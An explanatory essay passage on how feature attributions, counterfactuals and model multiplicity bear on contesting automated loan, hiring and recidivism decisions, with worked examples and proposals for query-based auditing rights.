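The blame for ten points moves from her income to her debt, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the bank could defend either in court. Bordt and colleagues construct a similar case with two population groups, where comparing a person with their own group instead of with everybody moves almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

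The bank might send only the true statement that an income of 50 would have been enough, without any attributions. A judge can order the bank to enter 50 instead of 40 and will see the model approve the loan, but still won't know that a late payment took ten points off the applicant's score, or that the late payment was someone else's.

Larger models can be explained in more ways. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. They explained its prediction for one person with four methods. Standard SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the most to capital gains. LIME and a second version of SHAP produced different patterns again. On the German Credit data, which describe borrowers by 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different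 counterfactuals for each person. That is too many to read, so someone has to choose among them, and there is no principled way to do it.

These experiments are illustrations, but broader comparisons have found similar disagreement. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four data sets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings), even for methods that people treat as interchangeable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that the methods LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients frequently contradict one another.

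*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that this shouldn't be called disagreement, because many of the methods compute different quantities and shouldn't be expected to agree. Before concluding that two methods disagree, one should check that they explain the same output, use the same reference data and have small approximation errors. This is a fair correction, but the bank can still choose which quantity to report if the law doesn't specify one. An applicant who reads that her debt was the main factor won't know that another quantity would have made it her income.

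Some choices affect explanations less. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested grouping numbers into bands, such as income brackets. With three bands of equal width, SHAP's attributions typically shifted by about 5% of their total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. But the top features stayed the same, so a notice listing only the two or three main factors wouldn't have changed.

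A court could also ask for several explanations and see where they agree. *XALIGN* (2026) compares two versions of SHAP with LIME on data including German Credit. It treats agreement as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one method, but not that the pattern is correct or causal. Comparing explanations would have helped the loan applicant, because the missed payment gets −10 with both reference groups. This only works if the court, not the bank, chooses which explanations to compare.

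### The same prediction from another model

The explanation also depends on which model the bank trained. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether patients' diabetes would get worse. The regression was right for about 71% of new patients and the forest for about 74%, and 94% of their predictions matched. SHAP's explanations of the two models could be quite different even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. In another test, on German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree-based model also worked for logistic regression.

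*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured this on a larger scale, with 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets. Each comparison correlated the SHAP rankings of two models that made the same prediction. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between tree-based and linear models. One reason is that a linear model can't represent an interaction between two features, so it spreads the effect over those features and others that correlate with them.

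The most important feature can still differ between models of the same type. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. The two are strongly correlated, so a model can predict about equally well by relying more on either. If a lender trains the model 20 times and changes only the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices), SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half.

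The paper proves that this is unavoidable. If two equally good models rank the two features in opposite orders, any single ranking that puts one feature above the other must contradict one of the models. A ranking therefore can't have all three of these properties: being faithful to each model, staying stable when the lender retrains the model, and being complete, meaning it ranks every pair of features. A computer has checked the proof. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% showed this instability.

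The two studies are compatible, because swapping the top two features barely changes the correlation between whole rankings. If two rankings of ten features differ only in the order of the top two, their correlation is still 0.988. But a notice that gives one principal reason would give a different reason under each ranking.

Only one model refused the applicant, so if it deducted points for her income, that is a fact about her refusal regardless of how another model would have treated her. But if another random seed would have ranked her debt ratio first, a court can't conclude from the deduction that the bank had a policy against low incomes, or that income is what makes borrowers like her risky. The bank also chose the model, and an examiner could hardly object to a random forest that is as accurate as the alternative.

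Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. With this method, the ranking changed less than 1% of the time in their tests. The average is useful to a researcher studying borrowers in general, but less useful to an applicant because it doesn't describe the model that refused her.

### No single correct explanation

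A court expects a witness to give a true account of what happened. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so even an expert who took it apart couldn't find one. The earlier model, for example, deducts 20 points only from people with both a low income and a missed payment. SHAP attributes 10 points to each factor, but attributing 20 to each is equally defensible, because changing either would restore all 20 points. Bordt and colleagues compare this to sorting data into clusters, where one can reject absurd groupings but can't prove which of two sensible ones is correct.

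Explanations can still be wrong. "An income of 50 would have been enough" is either true or false, and so is a SHAP value for given reference data. But no fact singles out one true statement as *the* explanation of the refusal.

Haufe and colleagues' advice to define the question first also applies to regulators. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions, but it can't tell this from the model's weight on sex. The model may be using sex to predict how well somebody will work, or as a suppressor, to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature.

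A precise question usually has a correct answer. For example, anyone who can run the model can find out whether the bank would have approved the applicant if only her postcode had been different. Because there is no one correct explanation, courts have reason to ask narrower questions, and they can still learn how a model behaves by doing so.

### What an attribution leaves open

A court might hope to use the attributions it already has to answer a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would have raised an applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive SHAP value for income doesn't establish that it would have. Suppose two models score people by income alone, and half the people in the reference data earn 20 while the other half earn 60.

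| Income | 20 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Score from model B | 0 | 15 | 12 | 20 |

The average score in the reference data is 10 for both models, so somebody who earns 40 gets an attribution of +5 under each. Earning 45 would raise this person's score under model A and lower it under model B. The attribution is the same for both models because it depends only on the scores at 20, 40 and 60.

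The theorem covers methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference from the average, and if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a person's data. Call the guaranteed chance of recognising the first behaviour the specificity and that of recognising the second the sensitivity. If the model could be any of a fairly wide range of functions, then

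$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee anything better than guessing.

This result covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on neural networks trained on standard data sets. They used each method to infer whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the person's sometimes did better on tables of data, but not on images. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the attributions reveal the direction of each effect.

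Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally what a person can rule out after receiving an explanation. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows. After the decision, she can exclude every model that gives her a different output. After the explanation $E$, she can also exclude those that would have produced a different explanation:

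$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x) = E(f,x)\}$$

An explanation is informative if it sometimes rules out a pattern of decisions about other people that was possible before. SHAP values and anchors are not informative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. Even if an applicant knows the attributions exactly, every pattern of decisions that was possible before is still possible for almost any group of other people. Collecting explanations from a thousand applicants doesn't help, because a deep enough tree can fit all thousand and still make any decisions about other people. SHAP values and anchors become informative if the applicant knows that the tree is shallow.

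This standard is strict because the applicant must rule out a pattern with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely. Their results don't depend on the bank acting in bad faith, so they also apply to a bank that is trying to help. The researchers still consider explanations useful for debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm.

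The theory also suggests guarantees that a regulator could ask for. If the bank can guarantee that its score never falls as income rises, the regulator can rule out model B in the table. A guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one possible is also useful, because it means no smaller change would have altered the decision. The searches companies use usually find a near counterfactual without showing that it is the nearest.

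### Checking an explanation from outside

People who distrust a company could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this would take. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule and the region around a person where it should hold. To test the rule, an auditor has to compare it with the decisions made about other people in that region. The smaller the region, the more cases the auditor has to collect.

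With many features, a region can be tiny even if it looks generous. Suppose it includes half of all applicants on each of 20 unrelated features. The share of applicants who fall inside it on all 20 is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

A campaign group with 10,000 refusal letters would probably have no one else in the region where a given person's explanation applies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in such settings groups of users can't verify explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Rules that cover many people, as some anchors do, are easier to test. The result doesn't apply to SHAP, which doesn't define a region.

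An applicant can dispute a false claim in a notice, such as a missed payment, but she can't check whether the bank has told her about every factor that affected its decision.

### Testing the model instead

An examiner who can query the model can invent a thousand applicants inside the region and see what the model decides, instead of waiting for suitable people to apply. But Bordt and colleagues point out that she then no longer needs the bank's explanation. If she suspects discrimination, she can enter her own test cases and compare approval rates for men and women, or for men and women who would have repaid. She can also change one entry at a time. After their negative results, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question and answering it by running the model many times.

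Different kinds of access would reveal different things about the refused loan.

| Access | What the examiner can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's explanation | According to the bank, an income of 50 would have been enough | Whether this is true, and what else counted |
| Queries | Without the missed payment, the model would have approved the loan | Whose payment it was |
| Queries and documentation | The credit bureau matches payments by name and year of birth | Whether it confused this applicant with somebody else |
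| The model, its code and training data | How the bank built the model, and what changes if one retrains it | Which of several sensible designs the bank should have chosen |

Even full access to the model won't reveal whose payment was missed. But queries show that the missed payment decided the case, and the documentation gives a reason to doubt the record, so the examiner knows what to ask the bureau.

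The examiner also has to make sure she is querying the model the bank used to refuse the applicant, not a later version. If the bank has kept logs, she can re-enter some past applications and compare the new scores with the logged ones.

With full access, an examiner could read the code, retrain the model and try other settings, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that this is always practical for a system that a large team has built. Full access also wouldn't identify a correct explanation, because none exists. They don't claim that queries can settle every legal question, and they call for more research on what examiners can establish with each level of access.

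Their claim that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model is too strong. *XAudit* (2022) studied how many queries an auditor needs with and without explanations. Some kinds of explanation save few queries in the worst case, but all of them substantially reduced the average number in its experiments. For the bank's formula, for example, a single LIME explanation gives all three weights, while an examiner who sees only scores needs four queries, one for a starting point and one for each feature. The difference grows with the number of features. These savings depend on correct explanations, and *XAudit* leaves auditing with incorrect ones to future research. An examiner can use the bank's explanations to decide what to test first, or compute her own in case the bank's are incorrect.

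A regulator has to choose explanation tools that fit the suspected wrong. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's algorithm. General explanation tools are designed to preserve as much information as possible, so they mostly describe the algorithm's average behavior. The lender's misconduct may lie elsewhere, for instance in how the algorithm treats one racial group. Tools that target the specific harm work better, both in theory and in the paper's application to consumer lending.

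A study by Stanford University and FinRegLab, a US research organisation, supports this. It applied tools from seven companies, along with several open-source tools, to models for approving loans. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a paper from the study, reports that automated searches for less discriminatory models can improve measures of fairness. A regulator can therefore use such a search to check directly whether a lender could have used a fairer model.

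### Could the law fix the method?

Much of the argument depends on the bank's freedom to choose how it calculates attributions. The law could restrict that freedom by requiring every lender to use the same version of SHAP with the same official reference data. Lenders could then no longer select the most convenient attribution, and a regulator could compare explanations from different lenders. Langenbucher and Bauer's proposal for a neutral body that produces standardised explanations would have a similar effect.

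This would be an improvement, but the bank would still choose the model, and a different model can lead to a different explanation. The comparison required by law could also be unhelpful. If it were with other refused applicants, and they had one missed payment on average, the woman's own missed payment would get an attribution of zero, and the explanation would leave out the one entry that is wrong.

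Lawmakers might do better to specify the question an explanation must answer. They could require the bank to list every entry whose correction alone would have reversed the decision. For the loan applicant, the list would contain her income, her debt and the missed payment, regardless of which distance measure or reference data the bank prefers. A computer could easily produce such a list even for a model with hundreds of features, at least if it only had to try a limited number of values for each.

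Such a list can still omit a mistake. If the applicant's income were 35, correcting the missed payment would not be enough for approval, so the payment would not be on the list. The bank would also have to show her the data on file.

### Would interpretable models solve the problem?

Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions goes further by removing the need for a separate explanation. If the bank publishes its formula, anybody can see that a missed payment lowers the score by ten points and can calculate the effect of any change. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave the deployer any discretion would have to forbid black boxes and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect such models to be harder to misrepresent, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

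The loan example suggests that interpretability alone isn't enough. The bank's model is about as simple as a model can be, but because the applicant saw only the attributions, the bank could still shift the blame from income to debt by changing the reference group. She needs the formula and her data, so a rule that required simple models but let banks keep the formulas secret would achieve little.

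A bank also has to choose between simple models. The Lasso, a common way to build a short scorecard, tends to keep one of two strongly correlated features and drop the other. Caraker and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of their instability, because one feature gets all the importance and the other none. A bank could therefore end up with a scorecard based on income or an equally accurate one based on the debt ratio. The applicant could read either scorecard, but she couldn't learn from it why the bank didn't use the other.

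Simple models may also predict less well. Blattner and colleagues conclude that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient if complex models predict much better and the lender's interests differ only moderately from the public's. In their lending data, complex models under targeted supervision did better than simple, transparent ones. This argument is about overall welfare, however, and assumes that a regulator carries out the supervision. If no regulator has the staff to do so, a formula that applicants can check themselves may protect them better.

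Financial supervisors already face this choice. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the limited explainability of complex models as a significant challenge for financial institutions and regulators, especially when banks use them in critical parts of their business.

### Enough to open an inquiry

An explanation can be useful without proving anything. A partial explanation can meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard, which requires only a serious possibility of error. If a bank tells an applicant in its notice that her postcode lowered her score, a regulator has good reason to look further, particularly because the bank had a strong incentive to leave this out.

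A notice that doesn't mention the postcode is much weaker evidence than one that does. Suppose 10 out of 100 lenders use models that rely heavily on postcodes. Notices from 3 of these 10 mention postcodes, as do notices from 2 of the other 90, because their explanation method exaggerates a small effect. A mention then raises the probability that a lender's model relies heavily on postcodes from 10% to 60% (3 of 5), while no mention lowers it only to about 7% (7 of 95).

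In this example, a regulator should investigate the five lenders, even though two of the investigations will find little. It shouldn't clear the other 95, because most of the lenders it is looking for are among them. Bordt and colleagues worry about this kind of false reassurance, in which an explanation makes a decision look objective or justified when it isn't. An applicant who receives a plausible notice about her income may never complain, so a regulator that relies on complaints will miss her case. It also has to test some lenders whose explanations look sound.

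## Evidence that a particular decision was wrong

A regulator that opens an inquiry still has to establish whether the bank's decision about this applicant was wrong, and "wrong" can mean several things. She might have repaid the loan even though everything on her file pointed to a default, or her file might have justified a loan that the model refused. In their 2026 paper on contestability, Freiesleben and colleagues define these errors formally and ask what evidence would prove each.

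### Three versions of a decision

Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she wouldn't. The *normatively correct* decision is to lend to exactly those who would repay:

$$d^* = y$$

The bank can't observe $y$ when she applies, so it has to rely on her features $x$. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of repayment among people with those features, and $\tau$ the level of risk the bank has chosen to accept. The *epistemically correct* decision ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge) is the best one the bank could make from the features alone:

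$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In practice the bank has only a model's estimate of that probability, $\hat{p}$, and the values on file, $\tilde{x}$. The *actual* decision $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})$ is therefore 1 if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bank lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 70 out of every 100 people with the applicant's features repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, although it is normatively incorrect for the 70 who would have repaid.

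Both standards come from the bank's own aims. Objecting to the 80% threshold, or to the use of income at all, is a different dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the bank's own standards because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation the bank can hardly reject its own principles. Using these standards works best when the bank wants to know that it has turned away a good borrower. They leave open who should supply the evidence when the bank doesn't want to know.

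The definitions lead to four levels of contestability, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Level | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d^*$ | The bank refused someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d(x)$ | Her true features justified a loan |
| Somewhere contestability | $\hat{d}(z) \neq d(z)$ for some $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $\tilde{x}$ | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar |
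| Somewhere inaccuracy | $\hat{p}(z) \neq p(z)$ for some $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $\tilde{x}$ | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar |

If her file is correct, an epistemically wrong decision about her is also an error in her neighbourhood, since she belongs to it. A wrong decision also requires a wrong estimate. Neither inference works in reverse. For example, a model that estimates 0.95 where the truth is 0.9 is inaccurate but still makes the right decision. Almost every model is inaccurate somewhere near almost everybody, so neither a wrong estimate nor an error in her neighbourhood is a reason to reverse a decision.

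### What explanations and intuition can prove

Selbst and Barocas observed that people use intuition to judge whether a rule makes sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test how much such intuitions can prove. They take three common intuitions, assume that each is correct in the case at hand, and combine each with an explanation method that can reveal a conflict with it.

In a test on the German Credit data, a decision tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. These conflicting decisions violate the intuitions that nearly identical people should be treated alike and that asking for more money shouldn't help. However, the tree was a poor model. It classified about 68% of new cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct in about 70%. The example shows that such conflicts can occur, but it doesn't show that they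 are common in the models lenders use.

A counterfactual describes someone whom the model would approve and who is very similar to the rejected applicant. If the two deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual doesn't show which one.

**More income never hurts, and LIME.** Suppose LIME gives income a negative weight $w$, although a higher income never lowers the true probability of repayment. If LIME's line fits the model well enough, some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong. "Well enough" means that the average squared error of the line is smaller than

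$$\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot \text{income})$$

where the variance is taken over LIME's samples and the features vary independently. The reason is that a curve that never falls can't follow a falling line more closely than a flat line does, and this variance is the flat line's error. The theorem proves only that estimates are wrong. The model's estimate might fall from 0.95 to 0.9 as income rises, and everyone concerned would still get the loan.

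Suppose certain facts are always enough to justify a loan, but the model nearly always refuses people who meet some other set of conditions, called an anchor. If 8% of the cases near the applicant have those facts and also meet the anchor's conditions, and the anchor has a precision of 95%, the model can approve at most 5% of the nearby cases under the anchor. It therefore wrongly refuses at least 3% of all nearby cases. For this argument to work, the overlap has to be larger than the anchor's error rate.

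A counterexample shows why such errors don't prove that the applicant's own refusal was wrong. Suppose the bank has one feature, $x$, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals $x$. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank should approve people above 0.5. The model instead estimates

$$\hat{p}(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and so approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal. Her counterfactual is a person at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The two are close together and deserve the same decision, so there is an error. But both are unlikely to repay, so the error is the approval at 0.26, and the refusal was right.

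An applicant at 0.8 would also get an estimate of 0.4 and be refused, with an equally close counterfactual at 0.74. Here the refusal is the error. The rule that similar people deserve the same decision applies equally to both applicants, so it can't show which one has a good case.

One exception is a fact that should be enough on its own to get the loan. If people with savings larger than the loan should always get it, and the applicant has such savings, then refusing her was wrong. This argument needs only the rule and her bank statement, so the anchor adds nothing to it. It is hard to find a rule that always holds, though, since even a very high salary may not be enough for someone with large debts.

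Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to do no better, but they haven't proved it. In the example of the missed payment, the refusal was a mistake, but intuition wouldn't even lead anyone to suspect one, because the model rewards income and penalises debt and late payments, as anyone would expect.

### Equally good models that disagree

They then discuss three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models give different decisions for the same person. Some choices in training a model are informed, such as the type of model, but others are conventional, such as how fast it learns, or arbitrary, such as the random seed. Researchers call the set of comparably good models a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

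If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would grant, the applicant may have grounds to question the decision, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a number. Let $q$ be the share of equally good models that would approve her. If her features are recorded correctly, then for a model drawn at random from the set,

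$$P\bigl(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)\bigr) \ge \min\{q,\; 1-q\}$$

Suppose a bank trains ten equally good models, and four approve an applicant while six refuse her. If approval is correct, six of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, four are. At least four of the ten are therefore wrong, so the estimated chance that such a model decides her case wrongly is at least 0.4.

The 40% bound applies to a model drawn at random, but she already knows that hers refused her, so the bound doesn't give the chance that her refusal was wrong. The six models that refused her are either all right or all wrong, and counting them doesn't show which. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the same point, that multiplicity shows a prediction could have been different but not that it was incorrect.

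The bound also can't exceed one half, because the smaller of two shares can't be a majority. Even an equal split among the models shows only that a randomly chosen model is as likely to be wrong as right. Reversing the decision on that basis requires a further rule about who should get the benefit of the doubt.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, propose such a rule for prisons in Catalonia. These prisons have used software called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo trained 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy and fairness and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed for nearly 70% of these people, and the disagreements were mostly about people close to the threshold. Most inmates would therefore be unable to cite disagreement between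 models as grounds for contesting their assessment.

For the rest, they apply the criminal law principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt, and give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. About 29% of those released went on to reoffend. The published error rates imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 people:

| | One scoring model | Lowest score from 78 models |
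|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend, but flagged as a risk | 305 | 197 |
| Would reoffend, but not flagged | 49 | 90 |
| All errors | 354 | 287 |

The lenient rule gives about 108 fewer people a false warning but misses 41 more who reoffend. It makes fewer errors overall, partly because most people don't reoffend. The training data for the most recent years also included only people who had reoffended, which probably made each model too severe.

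This result doesn't transfer easily to loans. Singh and Castillo defend the rule for punitive decisions, where overestimating the risk harms the individual. When a borrower defaults, the bank bears much of the cost. The rule also becomes more lenient with every model added, since one favourable prediction is enough. A bank with 78 models would have to lend to an applicant even if 77 of them gave unfavourable predictions.

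### Who chooses the models

A bank that has to report how much its models disagree also decides which models to train, and that choice affects how much disagreement it finds. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity, the smaller of the two shares, and call it the *conflict ratio*. In one experiment, they generated artificial data in which half the cases had labels as random as a coin flip, so the true ratio for those cases was 0.5. They trained 10,000 decision trees with various settings on the same data and missed much of the conflict, but 200 trees, each trained on a different random sample of that data, came close to the true ratio.

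A bank could therefore make its decisions look settled by changing only the random seed or by training too few models. If equally good models are evenly split about an applicant and the bank trains only two, they will agree half the time, and the bank will then report a ratio of zero. The ratio it reports will average 0.25 instead of 0.5. With ten models, the average is about 0.38. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a ratio of zero may only mean that the set of models wasn't varied enough.

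The bank could fairly object to a set of models that is too broad. In a test on US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included every model within ten percentage points of the best one, which was right 78% of the time. A model that is right only 68% of the time is not comparably accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues require all the models to come from the same selection process, and the person sampling them to do so at random, without looking at the applicant's data.

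Another response is to remove the disagreement between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes methods that find groups of people on whom models disagree and bring the predictions for them closer together. The methods check these corrections against data held back from training. If the held-back data show that people like the applicant usually repay, the correction is useful evidence. But if a bank only averages its models until they agree, it learns nothing new about her and removes the disagreement she could have cited in a complaint.

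### Wrong data

The missed payment in the loan example belongs to another category, incorrect feature values. For this category, Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the model decides correctly whenever it receives correct data. If the applicant proves that her true features are $x$ rather than the recorded $\tilde{x}$, and the model's decision differs between the two, $\hat{d}(x) \neq \hat{d}(\tilde{x})$, then the original decision was epistemically wrong.

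Once the loan applicant proves that the late payment was her namesake's, her score rises from 10 to 20, which is enough for approval. Her evidence shows more than the evidence from multiplicity, because it identifies the error, the correct value and the resulting decision.

The multiplicity bound gives her a reason to doubt the choice of model if her data are correct, but the argument from wrong data depends on the model being correct, so she can't simply combine the two. If she insists that the bank's choice of model was arbitrary, she weakens her claim that a corrected score of 20 entitles her to the loan.

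It also matters whether the bank corrects the file before it compares models. If it runs ten models on the uncorrected file, all ten may penalise the missed payment and refuse her. The conflict ratio would then be zero, and the decision would look beyond dispute. If the bank corrects the file first and nine of the ten models then approve her, she has a strong case that barely depends on which model the bank chose.

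### Facts the model never considered

A decision can rest on correct data and a good model and still ignore something important. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts, handwritten notes or the version history of her essay. They call such facts *overruling evidence*. If $E$ stands for the additional features and $e$ for their values in her case, the evidence overrules the decision when

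$$d_X(x) \neq d_{X,E}(x, e)$$

where $d_X$ is the correct decision based on the original features and $d_{X,E}$ the correct decision based on all of them.

Suppose that, judging by the essay alone, there is an 80% chance that the student cheated, or odds of 4 to 1. Her version history shows many hours of gradual editing. If 80% of honest students could produce such a history but only 5% of cheaters could, an honest student is 16 times as likely as a cheater to have one. Dividing the odds of cheating by 16 gives 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The school may have been right to suspect her because of the essay, but it would be wrong to punish her now.

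The philosophical basis for this is Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that perfect predictions based on more features lead, on average, to no more wrong decisions than those based on fewer. If wrong decisions are simply counted, however, this holds only for a decision threshold of one half.

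Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, and a group of applicants has a 92% chance. The bank approves all of them and is wrong about 8%. Then it learns something that splits the group in half, with chances of 99% and 85%. It now refuses the second half, although most of them would have repaid, and its error rate rises to 43%. The bank is still better off if a default costs it nine times as much as losing a good customer, as the 90% threshold implies. Its average cost per applicant falls from 0.72 to 0.47 times the cost of losing a good customer. New evidence therefore improves decisions when errors are weighted by how much they matter to the decision maker, but it can leave more people wrongly refused.

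The bank has no model for arbitrary new facts, so the applicant has to explain why hers should change its estimate, and the two sides will probably end up negotiating. She is also likely to present only the facts that favour her, so the bank has reason to ask about others. Sometimes no evidence could show in advance that the decision was wrong, as when a person whose prospects look hopeless later wins the lottery and repays.

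### Three ways to let people query a model

People who can't use the model can't get most of this evidence. Three proposals would let them enter altered data and see the resulting decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the data on file and have *what-if access*, the right to get the model's output for a limited set of relevant inputs that the applicants choose. This fits their argument about wrong data, because the loan applicant could remove the missed payment, see the score rise to 20, and know that evidence about the payment was worth collecting.

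Huang and Grote propose letting people make a limited number of queries with help from a case worker, mainly to test their own suspicions. Kyle Behm, for example, could have checked whether a better personality test result would have got him an interview, and then whether being of a different race would have. Because the applicant picks the questions, the employer can't select only the convenient answers. The limit means the applicant has to decide whether to test the most plausible suspicion first or spread the queries over different kinds of features. Huang and Grote suggest that a published summary of the features the model relies on most could help with this choice.

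Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sets out the most detailed scheme, a right of *counterfactual interrogation*. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could make 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. If the organisation hadn't kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. The queries would mostly test changes that should make no difference, such as a different name or date format. Any of four results would be grounds for an appeal:

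- The change reverses the decision.
- It moves the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the ranking by more than 5 points, and the person was within 10 points of the threshold.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer. An employer's software rejects her because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, and replacing the older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69. The organisation would then have to justify the difference, but the decision would stand until someone had judged its answer.

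The graduation year is good evidence that the software penalises age. The technologies are weaker evidence, because an employer may really need somebody who knows the newer ones. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes ought to be irrelevant, and leaves this to whoever hears the appeal. The theorem about similar people also applies here. If Maria and her younger double deserve the same decision, the software is wrong about one of them, and it may have overrated the double. That possibility matters if Maria claims that she deserved an interview, but not if her complaint is age discrimination, because then the different treatment is itself the wrong.

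| | What-if access | Repeated queries with a case worker | Counterfactual interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Seeing whether corrected data would change the decision | Testing the person's own suspicions | Finding reactions to details that shouldn't matter |
| Limit | A limited set of relevant inputs | A small number, to protect privacy | 50 queries |
| Help for the person | Not specified | A case worker | Standard sets of tests and publicly funded services |
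| What a successful query leads to | Reversal, if she can also prove the correct data | A demand for review | An appeal in which the organisation must justify itself |

### Costs, gaming, privacy and trade secrets

With unlimited queries, someone could rebuild the model or infer sensitive information about the people in its training data. Huang and Grote point out that the techniques that prevent this require a limit on the number of queries. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a complex system, which is plausible for a large neural network but wrong for the linear scorecards that many lenders use. If the interface returns exact scores, 50 queries reveal the whole formula of a scorecard with up to 49 numerical features. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would protect the formula better, but would hide changes that move the score without reversing the decision.

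Revealing a scoring formula can benefit the bank if people respond by paying their bills on time. But if the score depends on their email provider, they can switch provider without becoming any more likely to repay. Huang and Grote worry that people who are already well off will find this easiest, which could increase inequality. Stewart replies that civil rights groups have tested US landlords with paired applications since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. For fraud detection, where people have a stronger motive to deceive, licensed representatives would make the queries instead.

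A company could also program its software to recognise test queries and answer them more fairly than real applications, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections with unusual queries, records of any difference between test and normal operation, and penalties.

The scheme would also produce false alarms. By Stewart's own rough estimate, about 40% of changes would shift a person's ranking enough to trigger a review if the limit were 10 percentile points, and about 8% if it were 20. At the proposed limit of 15, a person who used all 50 queries could expect between 4 and 20 triggers, so nearly everybody who persisted would have grounds for an appeal. Whoever hears the appeal should at least know how many changes the person tried.

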